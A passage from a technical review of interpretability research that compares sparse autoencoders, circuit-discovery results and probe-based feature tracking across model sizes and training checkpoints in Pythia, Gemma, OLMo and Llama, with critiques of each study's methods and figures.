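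Which of these effects dominates depends on two rates. Suppose that a feature's frequency falls with its rank i as i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of dictionary entries representing it. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the dictionary size. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large would find 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was curved, that feature took up so many entries that a dictionary of 100 million entries found just 3 million features.

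Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody has measured either rate in a language model. The SAEs in their experiments stopped adding entries early when the points also varied in distance from the centre, and real features may have that shape. Larger models may still need more entries either because they represent more features or because their SAEs divide common features more finely. The GPT-4 results cannot distinguish these explanations, because reconstruction error is the same in both cases.

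### Different seeds find different features

Training an SAE twice on the same activations gives two different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed and matched the directions in the two dictionaries to be as similar as possible. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same entry in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In a 32,000-entry dictionary for Pythia-160M, 42% of entries were shared, compared with 30% in a 131,000-entry dictionary for Llama 3 8B.

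Entries that recurred across more seeds had better descriptions on average. Some unmatched entries also had high-scoring descriptions, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so the unmatched entries are not all noise. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in none of the others. If an SAE finds a feature in a large model but not in a small one, a second SAE trained on the small model might still find it.

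Paulo and Belrose report that SAEs share more features in smaller models when the ratio of dictionary size to model width is about the same. Within one model, sharing fell when the dictionary was larger or more entries were active, and rose with longer training. Sharing was 42% for Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama, but Llama's dictionary was four times as large, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of model size.

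Delisle and Tan found the opposite in Pythia. The share of dictionary entries with a match in another run was 47% at 70M, 49% at 160M, 63% at 1.4B and 62% at 6.9B. Their dictionaries were much smaller relative to the models, and they trained them on the residual stream, whereas Paulo and Belrose mostly used the output of an MLP.

The way they counted entries could also have produced the increase. They left out entries that were active on fewer than about one token in a thousand, which removed about 1% of the dictionary at 160M, 20% at 1.4B and 44% at 6.9B. Paulo and Belrose found that the least frequently active entries tended to have no match. If none of the excluded entries had a match, the shares of the whole dictionaries would be 46%, 49%, 50% and 35%, lowest for the largest model. That is a worst case, but it leaves the direction of the trend uncertain.

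### A few very large activations

In many transformers, a few tokens, often including the first one in a text, have extremely large values in a few entries of the residual stream. These massive activations can make almost all the variance lie along one direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this main direction accounts for 99.9% of the variance at the middle layer. An SAE can then score very well by reconstructing that direction and little else. Delisle and Tan therefore measured the error in the remaining directions separately, which is approximately

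error outside the main direction = total error / (1 − share of variance along the main direction)

In Pythia-6.9B, the total error is 1.28% and the main direction holds 95.5% of the variance. The error in the remaining 4.5% of the variance is 1.28% / 0.045, or 28%.

The distortion also affects which entries seem important. Researchers often rank entries by how much removing each one raises the model's loss. An SAE can build the main direction from many entries that each point partly along it, as long as their other components cancel. Removing one entry stops those components from cancelling fully and damages the model's predictions, so the entry ranks highly. SAEs trained with different seeds use different combinations, so these top-ranked entries rarely recur across seeds.

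Delisle and Tan measured both effects at four sizes of Pythia. The 70M model comes from the deduplicated version of the suite and the others from the standard one.

| | 70M | 160M | 1.4B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance along the main direction | 82% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| Total error | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Error outside the main direction | 11% | 15% | 23% | 28% |
| Top 50 entries with a match in another run | 47.5% | 13% | 6% | 4% |
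| The same, with the main direction removed before training | 81% | 83% | 92% | 95.5% |

The total error is highest for the 70M model, but its SAE is the most accurate of the four outside the main direction. The error outside that direction is consistent with the OpenAI finding that larger models are harder to reconstruct, even though the dictionaries here grow with the models' width. However, the number of active entries stays at 64 while the width rises from 512 to 4,096, so the SAEs for larger models have to reconstruct more values from the same number of active entries.

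The last two rows reverse the trend for important entries. With an ordinary SAE, these entries seem to become almost entirely arbitrary as Pythia grows. When Delisle and Tan removed the main direction from the activations, trained the SAE on the rest and then added the direction back, the same measure rose with size. The cause is therefore the dominance of one direction, which does not increase with size in every family. In Gemma 2, the main direction holds less of the variance in the 9B model than in the 2B model, and 87% and 92% of the top entries have a match even with ordinary SAEs.

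An experiment with subject-verb agreement shows how this could mislead someone comparing models. Delisle and Tan chose up to five of the top 50 entries and replaced their values with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. They counted an edit as successful if it switched the verb but copying values from a sentence in which only another noun had changed did not. With ordinary SAEs, the success rate was 75% at 70M and essentially 0% at the three larger sizes, which could suggest that the larger models had no usable entries for grammatical number. With the main direction removed, the rate was 76% at 70M, 18% at the next size, 67% at 1.4B and 0% at 6.9B, where they tested only one seed.

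Comparisons across layers and with untrained networks need the same correction. In Pythia-1.4B, the main direction accounts for about 93% of the variance at the middle layer but 11% at the last. At the middle layer of Pythia-160M, it accounts for 92% after training and about 4% in networks with random parameters. Comparing reconstruction scores that include this direction therefore means comparing activations whose variance is distributed very differently.

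### SAEs and simpler methods at two or more sizes

*AxBench* gives the most direct comparison by size. It tested probes and SAEs on the same concepts, using SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for Gemma 2. The concepts came from the SAEs' own published labels, which should favour the SAEs. Detection scores are AUROCs. Steering scores run from 0 to 2 and combine how well a response expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text. Each cell gives results for two layers.

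| Method | Detection, 2B | Detection, 9B | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.910, 0.921 | 0.940, 0.943 | 0.698, 0.731 | 1.075, 1.072 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.948, 0.946 | 0.955, 0.921 | 0.297, 0.178 | 0.322, 0.158 |
| SAE, published labels | 0.735, 0.755 | 0.631, 0.659 | 0.177, 0.151 | 0.191, 0.140 |
| SAE, entries chosen with labelled examples | 0.924, 0.911 | 0.924, 0.907 | 0.166, 0.132 | 0.186, 0.143 |
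| Word counts | 0.909, 0.931 | 0.904, 0.912 | – | – |

With the published labels, the SAEs detect concepts about 0.1 worse in the 9B model than in the smaller model. The drop disappears when labelled examples are used to choose the feature for each concept, so the published labels are a more likely cause than the SAEs themselves. Even then, the SAEs do no better overall than a classifier that counts words. Steering scores for SAEs and difference-in-means hardly change with model size, while those for prompting rise by about half. Linear probes detect concepts far better than SAEs but steer worse at both sizes, with steering scores between 0.09 and 0.11.

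Better labels may also improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched SAE entries in Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with the best-matched entries scored below prompting but close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that scored about 0.6 in *AxBench* on this model. They kept only the 50 best matches and tuned the strength for each one, whereas *AxBench* sampled its concepts from the published labels. Their results therefore apply to an SAE's best entries and may not hold for a concept chosen in advance. They did not test the 2B model, so it is unknown whether better labels would help equally at both sizes.

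Delisle and Tan compared classification probes on a few SAE features with probes on the whole activation. The tasks were to identify the sentiment of film and product reviews, the topic of news stories and the emotion in short texts. The table gives average accuracy for their ordinary SAEs.

| Model | 20 SAE entries | 100 SAE entries | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 73.7% | 77.8% | 79.2% |
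| Pythia-1.4B | 78.8% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 79.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5% | 83.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.8% | 83.9% | 86.4% |

Classifiers are more accurate in every model when they use the whole activation rather than SAE entries. With 100 entries, the gap is 1.4 points in Pythia-160M, 1.3 in Pythia-1.4B and 3.0 in Pythia-6.9B, and it also widens slightly with model size in Gemma. These properties are easier to classify in larger models, but the SAE captures a little less of the improvement. A dictionary that grew faster than the model's width might close the gap.

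Two newer resources so far add little evidence about the effect of model size. *SAEBench* (2025) tests concept detection, the separation of related features and automatic descriptions, but it mainly compares SAE designs. According to Delisle and Tan, its results show that improving the balance between sparsity and reconstruction error does not reliably improve scores on those tests. The second resource is Gemma Scope 2, Google's collection of SAEs for Gemma 3. Delisle and Tan found that in the SAEs for the 1B model, the error outside the main direction was typically 2.1 times the total error. They did not test the larger Gemma 3 models or compare these SAEs with simpler methods.

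## Whether circuits found in one model hold at other sizes and checkpoints

A circuit is a small set of model components, such as attention heads and MLPs, and the connections between them that together reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. Researchers usually find circuits in one finished model. A result could carry over to another size or checkpoint in three ways: the model may use the same heads, use the same types of head, or follow the same steps. The evidence for these three claims differs a lot. Most of it comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, in which Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits throughout the training of Pythia models.

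### Scoring connections with gradients

Because all components share the residual stream, each component's output can reach every later component. Circuit researchers call each of these connections an edge. To test an edge, they run the model on a prompt but replace the value passed along that edge with the one from a corrupted prompt, which calls for a different answer. The edge matters if this replacement changes the model's output.

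This exact test needs a separate run for every edge. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small. Counted the same way, Pythia-160M has about 32,000 and Pythia-2.8B about 1.6 million. Each run of Pythia-2.8B also takes about 30 times as much computation as a run of Pythia-160M, so testing all its edges takes roughly 1,500 times as much.

Hanna and colleagues' method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), estimates the effects of all edges together. It uses gradients, which measure how much the model's loss on the task changes when a component's input changes slightly. For an edge from component u to component v,

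score = (u's output on the corrupted prompt − u's output on the original prompt) · average gradient at v's input

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the results. An earlier version used only the gradient on the original prompt. That gradient can be near zero even for an important edge, if the loss is flat near that prompt and rises only further away, so EAP-IG averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, usually five. It needs only a few passes through the model, however many edges there are. But *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that it requires a corrupted prompt aligned with the original, which favours tasks built from templates.

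In GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG's estimated scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact scores. But on a name-prediction task, circuits chosen using EAP-IG recovered only about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits chosen by exact testing quickly passed 80%.

Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when every edge outside it carried values from the corrupted prompt. If the full model gives "Mary" a logit (the score before conversion to a probability) 4 points higher than "John", the gap with the circuit alone must be at least 3.2 points. A circuit that passes may still omit components responsible for the remaining fifth of the performance, and two different circuits can both pass. Hanna and colleagues instead measure from the model's performance on the corrupted prompt. If the gap there is −4 points, their 80%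 threshold is only 2.4 points, so the same percentage can be a stricter test in one paper than in another.

### Four simple tasks

| Task | Prompt | Expected answer | Change in the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary gives the drink |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he | A female name |
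| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | 33 or higher | The first year ends in 01 |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are | The key |

Tigges and colleagues used 70 examples for each of the first two tasks and 200 for each of the others. They measured behaviour in models from 70M to 12B parameters. They searched for circuits at all 154 checkpoints of the models from 70M to 2.8B, but left the 6.9B and 12B models out of this search because of the compute it required.

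Every model except the smallest reached about the same performance by the end of training. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks faster. On the indirect-object task, models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned at about the same pace as the 160M model. The larger models' lower learning rates may partly explain this.

### The same components

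Individual attention heads do not keep their roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 began copying the correct name to the output after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for producing the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that behaviour while another head gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable throughout.

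Tigges and colleagues tracked whole circuits by calculating the Jaccard similarity between checkpoints, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Larger models' circuits were more similar across checkpoints, and their similarity varied less, although the pronoun circuits sometimes changed considerably late in training. Larger models' circuits may change less because lower learning rates make their updates smaller.

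Similarity scores also need a baseline, because circuits for unrelated tasks can share many components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks in the same model. The similarity was only 0.23 between circuits found for one task with EAP-IG and with another gradient method. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average edge similarities between 0.30 and 0.66 for circuits for variants of one task in one model. A similarity of 0.5 between two checkpoints could reflect components that the model uses for almost everything, and a low value could come from differences in the prompts or the method.

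Later work on other models confirms the turnover. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses only roughly 1B of its parameters for each token. If B followed A earlier in the text, induction heads predict B after the next A. The set of heads that first did this had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.29 to 0.33 with the final set, which means they would share about half their heads if the two sets were the same size.

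Some of that turnover is only in the heads' measured behaviour, because a head can appear to leave a circuit while still contributing to it. When Xu removed heads that had lost their induction pattern, the ones that had switched to detecting repeated tokens still mattered, since finding a token's earlier occurrence is one step in induction. Only the heads that now mainly attended to the first token had stopped mattering. Tigges and colleagues also tracked individual heads by their behaviour scores, so they may have overestimated turnover in the same way.

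A head in a 12-layer model has no designated counterpart in a 32-layer one, so the claim that models of different sizes use identical components has no direct meaning. Heads can differ even between models of the same size. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, retrained small transformers from different random seeds and matched each head to the most similar one in the same layer of another run. In one 8-layer model, the average similarity of attention patterns was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in a middle layer. Middle layers diverged more in deeper models. A difference between the heads of a small and a large model may therefore have little to do with size.

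#### Circuit size

Larger Pythia models tended to have circuits with more components. The correlation between model size and average circuit size was 0.60 for pronouns, 0.72 for both indirect objects and agreement, and 0.90 for greater-than. With one model at each of six sizes, a correlation below about 0.81 could easily arise by chance.

Larger models also have more components, from 54 heads and MLPs in the 70M model to 1,056 in the 2.8B model. Across the six sizes, the number of components has a correlation of 0.90 with model size. If circuits always used the same share of a model's components, the correlation between circuit size and model size would therefore be as strong as the highest one reported.

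The search limit may add to the trend. Tigges and colleagues considered only circuits with at most 5% of a model's edges, or about 180 edges in the 70M model and 80,000 in the 2.8B model. If a task needed 500 edges in both models, the search could find the full circuit only in the larger one.

### The same types of component

Tigges and colleagues scored the heads in each circuit for four known behaviours and added up the scores at each checkpoint. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion training tokens, and performance on the greater-than task improved immediately afterwards. Successor heads, which produce the next item in a sequence, appeared around the same time. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or as the models learned the indirect-object task. Copy-suppression heads, which make repeated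 words less likely, developed over the same period but at more varied speeds.

This is good evidence that the same types of head form early in Pythia models of different sizes. The timing is approximate, because 2 to 8 billion tokens is a fourfold range and Pythia has only three checkpoints within it. The researchers scaled each model's scores separately across its own training, so the curves can be used to compare when a behaviour appeared in each model, but not how strong it became.

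*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads that attend to the previous token appeared at similar checkpoints in every training run of Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model, when the runs differed by random seed.

The token counts do not carry over to other suites. In Xu's comparison, induction heads formed within about the first 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, but in OLMo 1B they reached the same threshold between the checkpoints Xu examined at 10 billion and 23 billion tokens. In OLMoE they were already present at the earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so they may have formed much sooner. These models differ in training data and architecture, and nobody has identified which difference causes the delay.

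Model size can also affect when parts of a circuit appear if the task is harder. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examined how OLMo-2 models use labelled examples in a prompt. Both the 1B and 7B models could copy a repeated label from the first checkpoint tested. Another part of the circuit keeps the model from giving a label when every label in the prompt is different. It was already working in the 7B model at 42 billion tokens, but appeared in the 1B model only between 315 and 839 billion. The 7B model could retrieve the label of the matching class by 630 billion tokens, but the 1B model never learned to.

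Pythia-1.4B performed at chance on this task at every checkpoint tested. The similar timing that Tigges and colleagues found may therefore hold only for tasks that even small models learn early.

### The same algorithm

To test whether the steps of a computation persist when heads change, Tigges and colleagues examined only the indirect-object task. They tested the models from 160M to 2.8B, using every checkpoint after the circuit had formed for the 160M model and about a third of them for the larger ones. The algorithm has three steps:

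1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that one name, such as "John", has occurred twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to direct the name-mover heads away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads copy the other name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

For each step, the researchers changed the output of the relevant heads only along the path to the next step. They divided the resulting effect by the effect of changing every head that could influence that step. The final step scored above 70%, and the others generally scored above 50%. Scores were similarly high in all the models and did not shift sharply during training, even as individual heads changed roles.

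Stable scores support the claim that these steps persist, but the circuits could still change in other ways. At a score of 50%, half of the measured effect comes from heads without the expected role. The scores also combine different types of head, so they could stay level if name-mover heads took over from copy-suppression heads. The types do differ between model sizes, as the 160M model's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, while the larger models' circuits do. The researchers also selected the heads anew at each checkpoint, so the test shows that some heads still perform each step but not whether they are the same heads.

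In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), Xu found much larger differences between suites. Xu chose heads by where they attend, replaced each head's output with its average over the prompts, and measured how often the model's top prediction was the correct name.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B (90.4% correct) | OLMo 1B (87.8%) | OLMoE (58.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
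| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

OLMoE's top prediction is often a word that isn't a name, so accuracy can understate what its heads contribute. Removing its S-inhibition heads left accuracy almost unchanged but reduced the correct name's average lead over the other name from 3.95 to 0.95 logits. Removing random heads from the same layers had varied effects, and the 17-point drop from removing OLMo's name-mover heads is not clearly larger than those effects. Even so, the heads that matter most differ between the three models.

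Removing name-mover heads did no harm in Pythia, which appears to contradict Tigges and colleagues. But Tigges and colleagues measured what heads contribute directly to the output, while Xu also allowed later heads to compensate for the ones removed. When Xu removed the name-mover and S-inhibition heads together, Pythia's accuracy fell by 53 points, and on average it scored the wrong name above the right one. This suggests that both groups of heads contribute but can partly replace each other.

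The importance of previous-token heads is also compatible with the three-step algorithm, since induction heads depend on them. The algorithm may therefore be much the same across Pythia sizes, while models from other suites rely on its parts to different degrees. The contrast between suites is stronger on the greater-than task, where removing the heads that Xu identified lowered accuracy by 69 points in Pythia 1B but by only 1 point in OLMo and 5 in OLMoE.

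### Harder tasks

Tigges and colleagues expected that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, might not follow the same pattern. Li and Subramani tested addition, Boolean logic, science questions and a question about the colours of objects, along with the indirect-object task. They studied five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They defined a task's circuit as the heads and MLPs that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

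The circuits found with EAP-IG were consistent across a task's examples, typically covering 88.6% of each example's components. But removing a task's circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Finding the same components at two sizes or checkpoints would therefore be weak evidence that both models solve a particular task in the same way.

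In circuits of individual neurons, by contrast, removing the neurons shared across a task's examples did 29.4 points more damage than removing another task's shared neurons, but these neurons typically made up only 3.9% of each example's circuit.

Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B through about 4 trillion tokens of training. The share of each example's circuit made up of components found in at least 95% of examples' circuits peaked at 44% to 67% within the first 32 billion tokens. Most of the later decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens, and for the rest of the main training stage the share was between 0% and 26%, depending on the task. Pythia's training ends at 300 billion tokens, so it may stop before much of this decline.

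The final training stage, on selected data, changed the indirect-object circuit further. Removing a larger circuit, built from the top 30% of components, lowered accuracy more than removing random components did. The difference was 50% to 70% of the original accuracy during the main stage, but only 9% to 13% after the final stage. A circuit found before the final stage may therefore describe the finished model poorly. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) found a related change when GPT-2 Small continued training on new facts. Circuit structure shifted during that training, and circuits with the later structure eventually performed 54% better, on average, than those with the earlier one.

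### Larger models

Direct circuit searches in models above about 8 billion parameters are rare. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the search by predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's. They learned a table of weights that converts importance scores for the small model's heads and MLPs into scores for the large model's. To score a table, they kept different numbers of top-ranked components and averaged how much of the large model's performance each set recovered. An untrained table scored about 0.25.

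| Multiple-choice task | Predicted circuit | Circuit found directly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer weakens as the difference in size grows. On this task, however, the predicted circuits for the 3B and 8B Llama models scored about the same. The predicted circuit fell behind the one found by direct search at 8B because direct search worked much better in that model. The close match at 3B is partly due to direct search working less well there.

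Some information does carry over. In the transfer from 1B to 3B, tables trained without the target task averaged 0.44 over six tasks, and shuffling the small model's scores lowered the result on every task. Matching layers by relative depth, without learning a table, did no better than using the untrained table. But the table is fitted to the large model's output, so its success doesn't show that corresponding heads play the same role.

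*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports edge overlaps of 0.67 to 0.82 between Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, with the highest value for modular arithmetic. Its method pairs features that activate on similar inputs before comparing their connections, which makes high overlap more likely. Overlap also does not mean that one circuit can perform another's task. Hanna and colleagues tested two GPT-2 Small circuits that shared 58% of their combined components, one for naming a word's category and one for naming a capital's country. The category circuit recovered 61% of the performance on the country task, but the country circuit recovered only 20% on the category task.

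## Following a feature through training

The attention heads in a circuit can change during training while the model's behaviour stays the same, and the direction that encodes a feature can change too. To follow a feature, a researcher has to choose which checkpoints to examine, whether to refit the method at each one, and which model behaviour to record alongside the feature. These choices can affect how early in training the feature seems to appear.

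### Choosing checkpoints and dating a change

Linguistic information in Pythia develops mainly between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so taking one checkpoint every 10,000 steps would miss most of that development. Researchers usually space checkpoints on a log scale, so that each step number is a fixed multiple of the last. This leaves large gaps late in training. If the step number doubles each time, the gap between steps 64,000 and 128,000 covers 45% of Pythia's training, and a feature could appear and fade within it.

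Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, examined 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, each roughly twice as late as the one before. At every checkpoint they trained new probes for twelve properties, such as part of speech, and scored them by selectivity. They dated each property by finding the interval in which selectivity rose fastest:

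rate of change = gain in score / (log of later step − log of earlier step)

The date is the midpoint of that interval on a log scale, which is the square root of the product of its two step numbers. If selectivity rises fastest between steps 512 and 1,000, the date is step 716. Wang and colleagues treat two dates as the same if they differ by less than a factor of about 1.4, or half an interval on the log scale.

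Dating a feature to the point where its selectivity changes fastest per unit of log training step works poorly on Pythia's full set of checkpoints. These are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so late checkpoints are very close on a log scale and a small chance change can produce a high rate. Using natural logs, a rise in selectivity from 0.10 to 0.30 between steps 512 and 1,000 gives a rate of 0.30, but a chance change of 0.01 between steps 100,000 and 101,000 gives a rate of 1.0. The rule would then date the feature to step 100,000.

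Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training loss depends on the directions a probe uses. They calculated the loss gradient at each activation, which shows how a small change in that activation would affect the model's prediction error. They then measured the share of the squared gradient that lies along the probe's directions. In Pythia-1B, a single random direction would on average capture 1/2,048 of the total. A probe direction's score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its share to this average, so a direction that captures four times the average scores 2. Finally, they subtracted the score of a probe trained on a control task.

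This measure first peaked before selectivity rose most steeply for 11 of the 12 properties in the 410M model and 9 in the 1B model. This suggests that training acts on a feature before a probe can read it well. But comparing the first peak of one curve with the steepest part of the other biases the comparison towards this order, especially since some properties had several peaks.

### Refitting or carrying a direction forward

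| Approach | What a high score means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a new direction at each checkpoint | Some direction works at this checkpoint | Whether the model still uses the same direction |
| Carry one direction to other checkpoints | The same direction still works | A feature that has moved to a new direction |
| Learn one dictionary for several checkpoints | An entry helps to reconstruct the activations at this checkpoint | A feature that gradually starts responding to different inputs |

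Fitting a new direction at each checkpoint also lets a flexible method appear to find a feature before the model has learned it. DAS finds an effect at step 0, before any training, and the most flexible alignment maps find the same algorithm at every checkpoint of Pythia-410M. Refitted methods therefore need a control task or an untrained baseline throughout training.

Carrying a direction forward avoids that problem but fails when the direction moves. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed features at the middle layer of Pythia-160M. Around step 1,000, most of the features' directions turned sharply, by nearly 90 degrees. A direction fitted at step 512 would therefore be almost useless at step 2,000, even for a feature present at both. After that the directions turned more slowly, and the final ones still clearly resembled those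 from just after the sharp turn. Carrying a direction back from the finished model is therefore reasonable for much of training, but not for the period when many features form.

Comparing a fixed probe with refitted ones shows how much of a drop in accuracy comes from an outdated probe. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, made this comparison on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The accuracy of a probe fitted before this training fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss. The remaining drop could mean that the model had lost some of the information, or that the information had become harder for a linear probe to read.

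### Comparing a feature with behaviour

A model's behaviour also depends on its readout, the matrix that converts the final activation into a score for each possible next token. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the readout changed most early in training, between steps 512 and about 1,600, in three sizes of Pythia.

One study compared the model's preference for "is" or "are" with a probe that predicted whether the subject was singular or plural. In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was close to perfect on simple sentences by step 512, while the model's choices were still at chance. Probes that used only the words of the prompt also stayed near chance. Judging by behaviour alone would therefore date agreement later than using the probe would.

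To test whether this delay depends on how fast the readout learns, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. They compared how well a probe and the model's output identified whether the next token was a common or rare one. The early gap between the probe and the output was larger when the readout learned more slowly. It closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, but only by step 2,048 at a quarter of the normal rate. These were single runs of a very small model, in which the readout holds 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

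The same delay could affect intervention results. The log odds-ratio depends on the scores of two output words, so an intervention may have little measured effect because the readout does not yet distinguish those words. A small causal effect at step 512 is therefore weak evidence that the feature is absent.

### Two grammatical tasks in Pythia-1B

Arora and colleagues used CausalGym to follow two tasks through the training of Pythia-1B, refitting their methods at each checkpoint. The first uses negative polarity items, words such as "any" that need a negative word earlier in the sentence. After "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the model should give "any" a higher probability than "some", and the reverse if the sentence starts with "The".

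The second task uses filler-gap sentences, in which a question word stands for something missing later in the sentence. "My friend reported that the uncle forged the painting with the help of" needs a word such as "him" next. If "who" replaces "that", the sentence should end there. The table shows where in the sentence interventions had an effect.

| Checkpoint | Negative polarity | Filler-gap |
|---|---|---|
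| Step 1,000 | Effects at "No" in all but the last layer, and at the main verb "landed" | – |
| Step 2,000 | "has" becomes important in the middle layers, and the effect at "No" retreats to the early layers | Effects at "who", at the next word "the" and at the last word |
| Step 3,000 | "that" becomes another intermediate position | – |
| After step 10,000 | – | The verb "forged" becomes another intermediate position |

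In both tasks, the model seems to move information straight from the word that differs to the end of the sentence early in training. Later in training, it also passes the information through words in between. In the finished model, information about "No" travels through "that" in early layers, "has" in middle layers and "landed" in later layers. DAS found larger effects than the probe, but the two methods largely agreed on which positions mattered.

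Arora and colleagues conclude that the model learns these mechanisms in discrete stages rather than gradually. Their results are better evidence for the order of the changes than for their abruptness. All the changes in the negative polarity task fall at three consecutive public checkpoints, and the model processes about 2.1 billion tokens between each checkpoint and the next. At that spacing, a position that became important slowly over 1,000 steps would look the same as one that became important within 50. The learning rate also peaks between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the readout is still changing rapidly at the start of that interval.

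The filler-gap task gives better evidence of separate stages. The first positions appear at step 2,000, and the verb becomes important after step 10,000. Seven public checkpoints lie between those steps, so the delay is hard to explain by checkpoint spacing. The delay does not show that the verb's effect appeared suddenly, because Arora and colleagues give no threshold for counting a position as part of the mechanism.

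A stronger test would measure the size of each effect at closely spaced checkpoints in several training runs. The rerun of Pythia-160M, with a checkpoint every 50 steps, provides the closely spaced checkpoints, but only for a smaller model. Ge and colleagues found that some features in Pythia form gradually and others abruptly, so the answer is unlikely to be the same for every feature.

### Information from the prompt

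The features above concern rules of English, but Ravulapalli and Chadha followed information that a model can get only from its prompt. Each prompt assigns a one-word task to each of several names, adds distracting words, and then asks for the task of one name. The pairings are random, so the model cannot have learned them in training. In the main tests the prompt contains six pairs, so picking one of the six tasks at random gives an accuracy of 0.167.

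At the end of training, the accuracy of a probe on the middle layer was close to this baseline in Pythia-160M and 410M, but reached 0.65 to 0.71 in the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models. Accuracy rose during training in the three larger models and showed no reliable trend in the two smaller ones. The information therefore seems to become readable somewhere between 410M and 1B, and accuracy improves little with size beyond that. Depth cannot explain the difference, because the 410M model has 24 layers and the 1B model has 16. Width could contribute, but it cannot explain why accuracy rises during the training of a single model. Ravulapalli and Chadha left out Pythia-2.8B because some of its checkpoints have duplicate weights.

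The figures also depend on which layer is probed. In a second version of the experiment on Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha chose one layer using separate data and kept it for all checkpoints. Probe accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972, well above the middle-layer result, while the model's own accuracy reached only 0.610.

#### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

In another test, Pythia-1.4B got 330 of 400 prompts wrong at step 1,000 and 272 wrong at the end of training. The probe was right on 23% of the early errors and 83% of the late ones. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that the finished model has the answer but loses it before the output.

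However, the output scores can contain information about which option is correct even when the model chooses the wrong one. Suppose the model always scores option A at 0, and scores option B at −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct. It always chooses A, but the correct option can be determined from B's score.

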